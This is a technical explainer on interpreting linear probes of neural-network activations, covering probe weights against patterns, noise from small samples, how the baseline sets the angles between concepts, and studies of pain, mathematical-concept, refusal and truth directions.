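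The match with the class means follows from the algebra. Least-squares weights are Σ⁻¹ times the covariance between activations and label, so multiplying them by Σ returns that covariance, which for a yes-or-no label is a multiple of the difference in means. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the pattern of a least-squares or LDA probe therefore adds no information beyond the difference in means. With logistic regression the match is only approximate. The maximum-margin weights for the reviews, (3, −1), give the pattern (18, 2), which is 6 degrees away from the difference in means.

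Patterns have a weakness that weights may not share. If y₁ and y₂ had a correlation of 0.5 in the probe set, the formula above would give the patterns (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0), with a cosine of 0.8, although the perfect weights would stay the same. Haufe and colleagues' general formula treats all the probes together. With the weight vectors as the columns of W, the patterns are the columns of

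A = ΣW(WᵀΣW)⁻¹

which restores the right angle here. It only helps if the researcher has labels for both concepts, and an unlabelled confound would remain in the pattern.

Haufe and colleagues simulated a square grid of 64 sensors whose measurements were 10% signal, 60% a distractor that partly overlapped with the signal, and 30% noise. They fitted logistic regression probes to 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each. Without a penalty, the weights correlated with the true signal pattern at only 0.44, while the patterns computed from the probes reached 0.96 to 0.99. The probes consistently had large weights in one corner of the grid that contained the distractor but no signal, which shows that weights can be stable without reflecting the concept.

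They found the same contrast in a real recording from 59 electrodes on a resting person's scalp. Electrical activity from one place in the brain spreads smoothly across the scalp, so the pattern of a simple rhythm should look as if it came from one source. For five rhythms, the best single source reproduced the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the weights with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. This check depends on how signals physically spread across the scalp, so it can't be used on language models.

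### A comparison of 150 probes

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap in two language models. They recorded activations while a model reasoned step by step, and inserted each one into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" otherwise. They then trained logistic probes to predict this label on 25 tasks at three layers of each model, 150 probes in total.

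| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC on held-out questions, middle layer | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Median cosine, pattern with difference in means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Median cosine, weights with pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Agreement between refits, weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Agreement between refits, pattern or difference in means | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The typical weight vector was thus more than 70 degrees from the direction in which activations differed between the classes. A cosine of 0.30 is far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.01. The cosine between w and a can't be negative, because taking the dot product of w with the formula for a gives w·a = 1.

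The algebra nearly guarantees the cosine of 0.99 between the pattern and the difference in means, so that value isn't independent evidence that the difference in means is the right description.

To get the agreement figures, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and took the cosine between the least similar pair of weight vectors. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, so the figures are higher than independent samples would give, but the weights still changed noticeably between versions.

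They conclude that the difference in means between recovering and failed activations is a stable property of each task and layer. However, activations from early in the reasoning were more likely to recover the answer, so this difference probably also includes whatever else changes as the reasoning goes on. The probes were more accurate than a control that could use only position, but the direction could still partly reflect position.

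### Which vector to use

The weights are the right choice for reading out a concept. A monitor that flags toxic text should cancel whatever interferes with its score, even if its weight vector then points in a very different direction from toxicity. Claims that concepts are orthogonal, clustered or circular describe how the network represents them, so they should rest on the pattern or the difference in means.

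A direction that describes a concept well can still predict it poorly. In the three-number example, scoring activations with the true pattern (1, 0, 0) gives a correlation with y₁ of only 0.32. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) probed a vision model trained to recognise individual gorillas. Logistic regression predicted an unfamiliar gorilla's sex with an AUC of up to 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the difference in means. They infer that the model's representation of sex is not simply the axis that joins the two class means. But the difference in means would also score poorly if it were the right description and the pictures varied strongly along it for reasons unrelated to sex.

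To check whether two concepts interfere with each other, one can take the dot product of one concept's weights and the other's pattern. This gives the change in the first probe's score when the second concept increases by one. In the example, the change is zero even though the cosine between the weight vectors is 0.9.

Another option is to whiten the activations first, so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity. A probe's weights and pattern then point in the same direction, and the cosine between two probes equals the correlation between their scores. This correlation is 0 for the two perfect probes, but it depends on how often the concepts occur together in the probe set, so it isn't a property of the network alone.

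If a probe's score still contains noise, the pattern computed from its weights will also include directions that belong to the noise. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking the probe's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern. A researcher who has the labels can avoid this problem by using the difference in means directly.

### Noise from too few examples

The difference in means has its own problem, which is sampling noise. Suppose that activations have d coordinates and that each class has n independent examples. Suppose also that the noise is isotropic, meaning that in every coordinate the examples scatter around their class mean with the same variance, here 1, and independently of the other coordinates. Each class mean then has an error with variance 1/n per coordinate, and the difference between the two means has 2/n. Over all coordinates, the squared length of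 the error averages

2d/n

With d = 4,096 and n = 100, this is 81.9. If the true difference has length 5, its squared length is 25, so most of the estimated vector is noise.

Now compute the direction twice from separate samples. The two estimates share the true difference but have unrelated errors, and in a space this large, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles. The expected cosine between the estimates is therefore about

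25 / (25 + 2d/n) = 25 / 106.9 = 0.23

The same concept in the same network would give two directions about 76 degrees apart. The table shows how this changes with the number of examples, and how well the estimated direction would separate new examples:

| Examples per class | Cosine between two estimates | Cosine with the true direction | AUC on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
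| 100 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.999 |
| 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.000 |

With 100 examples per class, the probe already has an AUC of 0.96, but measuring the concept's geometry takes far more data. Prediction requires only a modest overlap with the true direction, because the noise in the estimated direction adds little to the difference between the classes on new examples.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so d in the formula is replaced by the within-class variance summed over all coordinates. If a few directions account for most of that variance, the result is also less predictable, because the two errors may happen to point in the same direction or in opposite directions.

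The examples are often not independent either. Nolting and colleagues had thousands of pictures for their sex probe, but the pictures came from only 15 male and 31 female gorillas. For a direction meant to apply to new gorillas, the effective number of examples is closer to the number of animals than to the number of pictures.

### The split-half ceiling

Researchers don't know the true difference, but they can estimate the noise from the split-half agreement r, the cosine between the directions from two halves of the data. Each half's direction then has an expected cosine of about √r with the true direction. For two concepts A and B, with directions computed from separate examples,

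observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A × r_B)

Even if A and B were the same direction, their observed cosine would on average be no higher than the square root.

Suppose the ceiling is 0.23 and two concepts have a measured cosine of 0.20. Without correction, they are 78 degrees apart, which many people would call nearly orthogonal. Dividing by the ceiling gives 0.87, or 30 degrees. If the ceiling were 0.94, the corrected cosine would be 0.21, and the concepts really would be nearly orthogonal. The low cosines that researchers report between truth probes need this correction too.

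Each half contains only half the data, so its agreement understates that of the full sample. For a difference in means, the agreement to expect between two full-sized samples is

2r / (1 + r)

With 100 examples per class, probes trained on halves of 50 would have an agreement of 0.13, from which the formula recovers 0.23. It is simplest to compute the cosine between two concepts from halves as well, using the first half of the data for one concept and the second half for the other. Averaging over many random splits makes the result depend less on how the data happened to be split.

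The highest cosine that two measured directions can reach depends on the method used to find them. Suppose that the measured directions for two concepts have a cosine of 0.5, and that they are as repeatable as the earlier ones from English text. With logistic regression, where the agreement was 0.516, a cosine of 0.5 is about as high as identical concepts could score. With differences in means, where the agreement was 0.858, it corresponds to a true cosine of 0.58, or an angle of 54 degrees.

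If the ceiling is very low, a small error in it changes the corrected cosine greatly, and the result can exceed 1. The only real remedy is more data. The correction also removes only random noise. The perfect weights (1, 0, −3) and (0, 1, −3) would be the same in every sample, so their ceiling is 1 and their misleading cosine stays at 0.9. For the same reason, the correction doesn't remove a confound present in both halves.

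A stricter test compares datasets from different participants or texts. Brain-imaging researchers sometimes compare patterns this way. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, predicted self-reported ethnicity or race from brain scans in two datasets, one of adults and one mostly of children and teenagers. They converted the weights into patterns with Haufe's formula, and the resulting maps of brain regions correlated at 0.73 between the datasets.

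### Accurate probes that do not repeat

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, report some extreme cases of accurate probes with irreproducible weights. They studied a network of 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, a high-level one and a low-level one, with 512 numbers per grid cell in each. For mazes, they trained linear probes to predict properties of a cell, using five random seeds that also changed which mazes served for training. Agreement is the average cosine between weight vectors from different seeds:

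| Property of the cell | High-level accuracy | High-level agreement | Low-level accuracy | Low-level agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100.0% | 0.79 | 100.0% | 0.84 |
| On the best path | 98.6% | 0.77 | 98.9% | 0.84 |
| Corner | 81.0% | 0.19 | 88.2% | 0.81 |
| Junction | 77.8% | 0.07 | 86.1% | 0.70 |
| Near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 | 89.8% | 0.34 |
| Near the start | 83.0% | 0.06 | 89.2% | 0.29 |
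| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 | 89.5% | 0.22 |

Random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.035. In the high-level state, the weight vectors for dead ends from different seeds were therefore no more similar than unrelated vectors, and measuring their angle to any other concept would be pointless. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how repeatable its direction was. In the low-level state, the probe for cells near the start was more accurate than the one for junctions, but its direction was much less repeatable.

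Some of these accuracies may also be less impressive than they look. At most 61 of a maze's 900 cells can lie within five steps of the start, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right for at least 93% of cells. The 83% is good only if the probe's examples were more balanced. Rodrigues and Kang compared weights rather than patterns, so the differences in means may well have been more stable than the weights.

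Rodrigues and Kang trained Sudoku probes to detect whether a digit broke the rules in its row, column or box. At the final step, the high-level directions for these three had an average cosine of 0.95 with one another, but each direction agreed with itself across seeds at only 0.71. Directions for different concepts shouldn't agree more closely than repeated estimates of the same direction. The likely explanation is that probes with the same seed learned from the same cells, so they shared sampling noise as well as any real structure. Rodrigues and Kang take the 0.95 as evidence of one shared direction for broken rules. They may be right, but a better test would be to compare the row direction from one seed with the column direction from another. If that cosine were also near 0.71, noise alone could explain why it falls short of 1.

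Noise can also make one direction look like several. In *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* (2025), a blog post about the directions associated with a model's refusal to answer, probes trained with different seeds ended up with distinct directions, which could suggest a subspace of several dimensions. When a reader asked why, the author attributed the divergence largely to the data, which had only about 120 examples, mostly about cybersecurity, and suggested that the probes had overfitted or become stuck in local minima. Penalised logistic regression has only one minimum, so overfitting is the more likely cause for a probe of that type. The author still thought a second, slightly better dataset was enough to reveal the structure.

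*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that refusal involves more than one direction. It reports geometrically distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals on safety grounds and responses to incomplete requests. Differences between categories are better evidence of several directions than differences between seeds, but their size still has to be judged against each direction's split-half agreement.

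### Penalties and types of probe

A penalty on large weights makes a probe more stable, and it is tempting to expect that it also brings the weights closer to the concept. With a very strong penalty this is true, since the weights then approach the difference in means. On the way there, the angles can go badly wrong. These are the results of ridge regression in the three-number example, with the penalty λ added to each variance in the covariance matrix:

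| λ | Cosine between the two weight vectors | Correlation of each score with its concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| 1 | −0.69 | 0.77 |
| 10 | −0.69 | 0.53 |
| 100 | −0.16 | 0.34 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.32 |

The two concepts are unrelated. Without a penalty, the probes' vectors are still similar, because both probes cancel the noise using large weights on the third coordinate. A moderate penalty discourages such large weights, so each probe instead cancels part of the noise by subtracting the other concept's coordinate, which makes the vectors nearly opposite.

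Converting the weights to patterns only partly solves this. At λ = 1 the patterns have a cosine of 0.55 instead of 0, because the scores still contain noise. Changing λ doesn't affect the difference in means, which is computed from the labels.

Haufe and colleagues also tested penalties in their simulation. Penalising the squared weights raised the correlation with the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, and penalising their absolute values, which sets many weights to zero, raised it to 0.65. Both were well below the 0.96 or more for the converted patterns. They also warn that a signal may be spread over many coordinates even when the probe has few nonzero weights.

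Probes fitted with different penalties may predict almost equally well. When Nolting and colleagues varied the penalty on their gorilla probes, the AUC on new animals changed by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network. But the penalty did change which training pictures contributed most to the probe. Rescaling the coordinates before fitting also changes the penalty's effect, even if the researcher converts the weights back to the original scale afterwards.

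In the later layers of the gorilla model, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which maximises the margin between the classes, gave nearly the same directions and almost identical AUCs. This agreement is some reassurance about the fitting, but it doesn't show that the shared direction is the pattern for sex. The training pictures were perfectly separable, and Soudry and colleagues' result implies that logistic regression with a weak penalty then approaches the maximum-margin solution anyway. A probe's weights point along the pattern when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in real activations.

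Nolting and colleagues also compared the gorilla model with the general-purpose vision model from which it was trained. Probes for sex were about equally accurate in both, but the cosine between their weight vectors fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. A low cosine alone doesn't show that the representation works differently, so they applied each model's probe to the other's activations. The swapped probes worked well through most of the network and less well near the output.

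The last-layer cosine of 0.25 could have several causes. Training on individual gorillas changes how the pictures' activations vary in general, and the probe's weights have to change to cancel that variation, even if the pattern for sex stays the same. Comparing the two models' differences in means, with a ceiling from splits that keep all pictures of one gorilla together, would show how much the pattern itself had changed.

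## Do the comparison examples fix the angles between concepts?

The angle between two concepts depends on the comparison set, or baseline, that the researcher chooses, even when the difference in means is measured perfectly. For example, pain sentences can be contrasted with neutral facts, with fear, or with a mixture of the two, and each choice gives a different vector from the same activations.

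### Three baselines, three angles

Suppose that the mean activations of three kinds of text are

pain = s + p
fear = s + f
neutral = u

where s, p, f and u each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The vector s is what pain and fear have in common, such as unpleasantness, while p and f are peculiar to pain and fear, and u is peculiar to neutral texts. The fear direction is always fear minus neutral, or s + f − u. Only the baseline for pain changes:

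| Baseline for pain | Pain direction | Dot product with fear direction | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | s + p − u | 2 | 0.67 | 48° |
| Average of fear and neutral | ½s + p − ½f − ½u | ½ | 0.22 | 77° |
| Fear | p − f | −1 | −0.41 | 114° |

Using the same network and texts, one researcher could report that pain and fear are closely related, another that they are nearly orthogonal, and a third that they are partly opposed. This example has no noise, so more data would not resolve the disagreement.

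When both directions start from the same baseline mean, the three means form a triangle, and the angle between the directions is the angle at the baseline mean. Moving the baseline mean changes this angle even if the two concept means stay fixed. A baseline mean halfway between them makes the directions exactly opposite, and a very distant one makes them nearly parallel. In principle, the directions can have any cosine from −1 to 1 depending on the baseline, although real texts limit where its mean can be.

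### What a shared baseline adds

In the first row of the table, only half of the dot product comes from s, the part that pain and fear really share. The other half comes from −u, which appears in both directions because both subtract the neutral mean. Without s, the cosine would still be 0.5.

This holds for any unrelated concepts. Let a and c be the means of two concepts and b the shared baseline, all at right angles and all of length L. Then

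(a − b)·(c − b) = b·b = L²

and each difference has length √2 × L, so the cosine is L² / 2L² = 0.5. If the baseline has a different length B, the cosine is B² / (B² + L²). A baseline twice as long as the concept means therefore gives unrelated concepts a cosine of 0.8.

Sampling noise in a shared baseline can also make unrelated concept directions look similar. If you draw three equally large random samples of the same kind of sentence and call two of them "concepts" and the third the baseline, the two directions will have a cosine of about 0.5, because the baseline's error enters both. A small baseline set makes this worse. With 100 sentences for one concept, 20 for the other and 20 for the baseline, noise alone would give a cosine of about 0.65. An easy remedy is to split the baseline sentences and use a different half for each concept.

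Another common choice is to subtract the grand mean, the average over all the concepts in the study. The k resulting vectors then add up to zero. If they all have length L,

0 = ‖v₁ + … + vₖ‖² = kL² + k(k − 1)L² × (average cosine)

and the average cosine between different concepts has to be −1/(k − 1). For two concepts this is −1, whatever they are. For seven weekdays it is −0.17, and for the 171 emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues studied it would be −0.006.

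The angles also depend on which concepts are in the list. Suppose the list contains two near-synonyms with almost the same mean, and one unrelated concept whose mean is at a right angle to theirs. The grand mean lies roughly on the line between the synonyms' means and the third concept's mean, so subtracting it makes the synonyms point in nearly the opposite direction to the third concept. The resulting cosine of about −1 would reflect the choice of concepts, and adding more concepts would change it.

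### How the pain direction was built

Tagliabue and colleagues chose a mixed baseline for their pain direction because pain has no clean opposite: someone who isn't in pain need not be calm or cheerful. Each of their two sentence sets has ten categories of 20 sentences. Five categories describe pain, which they define broadly:

- physical pain;
- psychological pain, such as grief;
- social pain, such as humiliation;
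- moral injury, meaning being forced to act against one's values;
- cognitive pain, such as repeated failure.

The five control categories each share a property with pain. Fear involves a threat, for example, and a weighted blanket produces a bodily sensation. The pain direction starts as v, the difference in means between the pain sentences and all the control sentences, so fear and negative emotion each make up a fifth of the baseline. Tagliabue and colleagues then computed the principal components of the control activations, kept enough of them to explain half of the variance, and removed them from v:

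v′ = v − Σ (cᵢ·v) cᵢ

where the cᵢ are the components. This is meant to remove large variations that have nothing to do with pain. But the controls also vary because some describe fear and others describe neutral facts, and the components can include that difference. In the example with s, p, f and u, if the control sentences clustered tightly around the fear and neutral means, their first component would be the fear direction itself. Removing it would lower the cosine between pain and fear from 0.22 to exactly zero.

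They built the directions for fear, negative emotion and the other controls against the neutral sentences alone, with a similar removal step, so in the first comparison pain had a different baseline from the emotions. The pain direction from the freer sentences had an average cosine of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, while fear and negative emotion had a cosine of 0.68. This looks like a cluster of negative emotions with pain well outside it.

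### The same pain sentences under other baselines

In a later version of the study, Tagliabue and colleagues rebuilt all the directions against one shared baseline, first the neutral sentences and then the pooled controls. They did this for 23 of their 25 models, because the activations of the other two contained invalid values. Barenholtz repeated all three constructions with static word embeddings, which also separate pain from the controls fairly well. The table gives cosines with the pain direction from the freer sentences:

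| Compared with | Original recipe | All against neutral | All against pooled controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, language models | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Fear, static embeddings | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Negative emotion, language models | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Negative emotion, static embeddings | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Pain from the template sentences, language models | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

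Against the neutral baseline, the gap between pain and the negative emotions disappears, and pain is closer to negative emotion (0.77) than fear is (0.66).

Tagliabue and colleagues now conclude that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion, as any aversive state would, and that a distinct part remains when this component is removed. By a rough estimate from the cosines against neutral, the fear and negative-emotion directions together account for about 60% of the pain direction's squared length, which leaves about 40% for everything else, including noise.

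The high cosines also need caution. If all the category means were orthogonal and equally long, the directions for two unrelated concepts would have a cosine of 0.5 when built against the neutral baseline and 0 under the other two constructions. By that standard, pain's cosine of 0.77 with negative emotion is clearly high, but its 0.58 with fear is only slightly above the value for unrelated concepts. Real means don't fit these assumptions exactly, so 0.5 is only a rough guide. The study's sentences about intense positive experiences would provide a better one. If their direction also has a cosine near 0.5 with pain when both are built against neutral, much of the overlap between pain and fear comes from neither being neutral.

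The evidence for a distinct remainder is better than the low cosines alone suggest. Under every construction, the two pain directions are closer to each other than the one from the freer sentences is to fear or negative emotion. The margin is narrow with the neutral baseline (0.92 against 0.77) and wide with the pooled controls (0.80 against 0.14). The 0.92 is probably somewhat inflated, because both pain directions then share the same baseline sentences and their errors. In the original recipe, each set has its own controls, and the cosine between the two pain directions is only 0.60.

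Overlap in the static embeddings depends on the baseline in nearly the same way, so averaged word associations are enough to explain both the large overlap and the small one. The embeddings differ from the language models on sadness. Its cosine with pain is 0.38 in the language models and 0.10–0.19 in the embeddings under the original recipe.

In the original comparison, sadness overlaps with pain more than any other negative state does. Tagliabue and colleagues point out that sadness is the control closest in content to psychological suffering. The overlap may also be larger because the mean they subtracted did not include sadness. They had deliberately written the negative-emotion controls mostly about anger and disgust, and added the sadness sentences later. Comparing the 0.38 for sadness with the 0.12 for fear is therefore unfair. Adding sadness to the pooled controls would probably lower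 its cosine too.

### What the controls leave in

A comparison set can cancel only properties that its examples have. None of the five control categories contains injuries, so Tagliabue and colleagues wrote another set of "numb" sentences, which describe injuries but say that nothing hurts. On the pain direction from the freer sentences, pain sentences scored about +0.7 to +0.9 standard deviations and numb sentences about −0.4 to +0.3. In every model, the numb sentences scored below the pain sentences but above all the controls without injuries.

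So the direction responds partly to injury. The effect faded when the researchers averaged activations over the whole sentence instead of using the last token, perhaps because the words saying that nothing hurt came just before that token. They consider injury a minor confound, which seems fair because real pain scored much higher.

Subtracting comparison examples can also add a component to a direction. To see which words the pain direction affects, the researchers multiplied it by the matrix that turns a model's final activation into word scores. It raised the scores of words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless", and lowered those of "calm" and "relaxed", but also of "fear" and "concern". They suggest that the lower scores for "fear" and "concern" help explain why pain and fear are easy to separate. But subtracting fear sentences should itself lower the scores of words about fear. In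 the example, the pain direction built against the average of fear and neutral contains −½f, even though its cosine with the fear direction is positive.

### Five versions of a mathematical concept

Gangloff compared five ways of constructing directions for 136 mathematical concepts. Two subtract a single set of texts, either about non-mathematical subjects such as cooking and law or about mathematics in general. Two more start from the general-mathematics version and remove either the direction from non-mathematical to mathematical texts or the top ten principal components. The fifth subtracts the grand mean.

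Since some concepts are special cases of others, Gangloff could also test how useful each version is. Texts about abelian groups, for example, should score fairly high on the vector for groups, their parent concept, and low on the vector for an unrelated structure. In the table, 100% is the score of the texts about the other concept itself, and the AUC measures how well these scores tell parents from unrelated structures. The results are for the 7-billion-parameter model:

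| Construction | Mean cosine between concepts | Score on parent | Score on unrelated structure | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 98% | 91% | 0.63 |
| Minus general mathematics | 0.73 | 96% | 86% | 0.78 |
| Same, mathematics direction removed | 0.63 | 94% | 79% | 0.82 |
| Same, top ten components removed | 0.78 | 97% | 91% | 0.80 |
| Minus grand mean | 0.00 | 76% | −3% | 0.90 |

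When all the concepts shared a single set of baseline texts, the mean cosine between concept vectors ranged from 0.68 to just over 0.8 across the four models. At a cosine of 0.80, about 80% of each vector's squared length is a component common to all the concepts. When the baseline texts are about cooking and law, much of this component reflects mathematics in general. Using general mathematics texts as the baseline should remove that part, but the concept texts apparently still differ from them as a group. Gangloff estimated which output words the common component promotes and found connectives such as "therefore" and "moreover", which are typical of mathematical derivations.

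Removing principal components hardly helped with the cosines, probably because the components describe how the texts differ from one another and so don't capture an offset that all the concept texts share.

Subtracting the grand mean removes the common component by construction, as Gangloff says, so the zero in the last row is no evidence that mathematical concepts are orthogonal. After the subtraction, 136 vectors of equal length must have an average cosine of −1/135, or −0.007, in any model and for any concepts. Subtracting the grand mean is still useful because it separated parents from unrelated structures best in every model, as the AUC column shows.

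Even so, these vectors were poor at identifying which objects belong to a structure. Gangloff therefore built another direction from questions of the form "Is x a c?", taking the mean activation at the object's name for objects that belong to the structure and subtracting the mean for objects that don't. On questions about objects left out of the fit, this direction separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.82–0.89, compared with 0.44–0.52 for the usual concept vectors.

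The improvement can't be attributed to the new baseline alone, because the texts and the token position also changed. Gangloff suggests testing every combination of the three changes. On longer texts about the objects, the new direction still got at most two of six close comparisons right. One such comparison was whether the integers or the non-abelian group S₃ form an abelian group.

### Opposites and absences

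Some concepts, unlike pain, do have an opposite. A researcher can contrast positive reviews with negative ones or with reviews that express no opinion. To see how much this matters, measure activations from the mean of the neutral reviews, and suppose that

positive = e + a
negative = e − a

where e is the expression of any opinion, a is its favourable direction, and the two are orthogonal and equally long. Built against neutral reviews, the positive and negative directions have a cosine of 0. Built against each other, they are 2a and −2a, with a cosine of −1. If e is twice as long as a, the cosine against neutral rises to 0.6, and praise and criticism look like related concepts.

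In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared such contrasts for sentiment, expressions of depression and political stance in five language models. For each topic, they wrote one target sentence and several comparison sentences. For example, the depression sentence about hobbies is "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal." Its comparison sentences describe hobbies that fill the speaker with delight (flourishing), interest them as much as before (ordinary functioning), or "have not lost their ordinary appeal" (explicit absence).

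They computed a difference in means on some topics and measured what share of the corresponding difference on new topics lies along the same line. For a single line, this share is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. They also fitted a conceptor, a filter that keeps several directions (here ten) at different strengths.

| Target and comparison | One line, Llama 3.1 8B | Ten directions, Llama 3.1 8B | One line, range over five models |
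|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment, against negative | 24% | 26% | 19–41% |
| Positive sentiment, against plain description | 53% | 63% | 11–66% |
| Positive sentiment, against "no strong feelings" | 88% | 89% | 17–93% |
| Depression, against flourishing | 23% | 67% | 20–34% |
| Depression, against ordinary functioning | 35% | 68% | 16–46% |
| Depression, against explicit absence | 80% | 84% | 29–89% |
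| Left-leaning policy, against right-leaning | 14% | 28% | 2–33% |
| Left-leaning policy, against plain description | 62% | 77% | 57–65% |
| Left-leaning policy, against undecided | 58% | 74% | 57–64% |

The choice of comparison examples also affects whether a concept seems to have one direction or many. In Llama, ten directions capture far more of the contrast between depression and flourishing than one does, but hardly more of the contrast between depression and its explicit absence. This pattern held in four of the five models, all except OLMo 3 7B. The estimates are imprecise, however, and one estimate of 23% has a 95% interval from 8% to 55%.

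Better generalization to new topics is not enough reason to prefer the contrast with absence. The sentences for explicit absence and for having no strong feelings probably use similar phrases whatever the topic, and a direction that detects those phrases would generalize very well. The political examples have a similar problem. The left-leaning and right-leaning sentences about health insurance both contain "I favor", while the plain description is about people discussing various proposals. Part of the direction from description to left-leaning policy must therefore be the statement of a preference, which right-leaning sentences share.

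### Whether any baseline is privileged

Even a neutral baseline affects the directions, because no text is free of properties. "The train enters the station", one of the neutral sentences in the pain study, has a subject and a style, and the baseline subtracts both from every direction. The grand mean does not rely on one set of neutral sentences, but it depends on which concepts the researcher listed. The 171 emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues chose include more unpleasant ones than pleasant ones, which shifts their average towards unpleasant. A baseline can work better for a particular task, as the grand mean did for recognising parent concepts, but that does not make its angles the only correct ones.

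The choice of baseline determines what the comparison measures. Subtracting neutral sentences from pain sentences shows how pain differs from ordinary description, including its unpleasantness. Subtracting the pooled controls shows how pain differs from the average of those controls. The simplest way to find out whether a model distinguishes pain from fear is to compare the two directly and test the resulting direction on new sentences, which doesn't require measuring an angle.

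A paper that claims two concepts are orthogonal should therefore report which baseline it used, and preferably show that the result holds for several reasonable ones. It also helps to report the cosine expected for unrelated concepts whose directions are computed the same way, because a cosine of 0.5 can mean strong overlap under one baseline and no overlap under another.

Some geometry doesn't depend on a shared baseline. Subtracting b from two means leaves the difference between them unchanged:

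(a − b) − (c − b) = a − c

Distances between concepts therefore stay the same, and so does a principal component plot if the analysis centres the vectors first. The arrangement of emotions by valence and arousal, for example, would look the same if the researchers had subtracted the mean of neutral stories from every emotion, but it could change if they had used a different list of emotions or removed other components.

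## Is there one direction for truth, or many?

A concept's measured direction depends as much on the examples that have the concept as on the comparison examples. Researchers can train a truth probe on statements about cities, answers to quiz questions or lies told in role-play, and each dataset may give a different vector. They have studied this effect most thoroughly for truth, partly because they hope to build lie detectors for language models. Some conclude that a model has a single direction for truth, and others that it has a separate one for each task.

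### True statements and their negations

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the main axis of variation among true and false statements about cities also separated truth from falsehood in several other datasets. This axis might have represented how probable a statement was rather than whether it was true. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave the statement. For negated statements, which help to distinguish the two properties, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

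In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why a model that only predicts text might represent truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so the truth of the text so far helps to predict what comes next. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly.

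Negation also caused the first well-known failure. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements did badly on the same statements with "not" added. Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes might detect a close association, like the one between Paris and France, which makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a two-dimensional subspace for truth, with a general direction g and a polarity direction p that reverses under negation. The difference between true and false statements is then g + p for plain statements and g − p for negated ones. If g and p are at right angles, the cosine between these two differences is

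cos = (‖g‖² − ‖p‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖p‖²)

The direction that separates true from false in plain statements is therefore nearly opposite to the one in negated statements when p is much longer than g, at right angles to it when p and g are equally long, and nearly the same when g is much longer. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in successive layers of one 13-billion-parameter model. Taking the difference in means over equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels p and leaves g.

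### Layers, instructions and model size

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both parts at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, p explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and g about 10%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues did their analysis, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers g dominated. If we treat these shares as squared lengths, the formula gives a cosine of −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

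A probe can be accurate on plain statements and still fail on negated ones. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on new plain statements. But up to layer 10, its AUC on the negated versions was near 0, meaning it scored nearly all the false statements above the true ones.

Even in later layers, the probe worked only for fairly simple statements. It did well on negated statements and on pairs joined by "and", but poorly on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on similar claims about two cities did not help much, giving an AUC of 0.57 on the five-city claims, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city claims themselves. Longer statements also differ in other ways, so the difficulty of counting may not be the only cause.

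Instructions changed the directions too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new directions for simple facts were almost orthogonal to the old ones. A probe trained on two-operation sums now identified true statements about cities with an AUC of 0.96, which it had done only weakly without the question. This may be because the probe detects the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to answer. Different wordings of the question, including one that asked for "True" or "False", gave similar directions, so the probe can't just be detecting a particular word.

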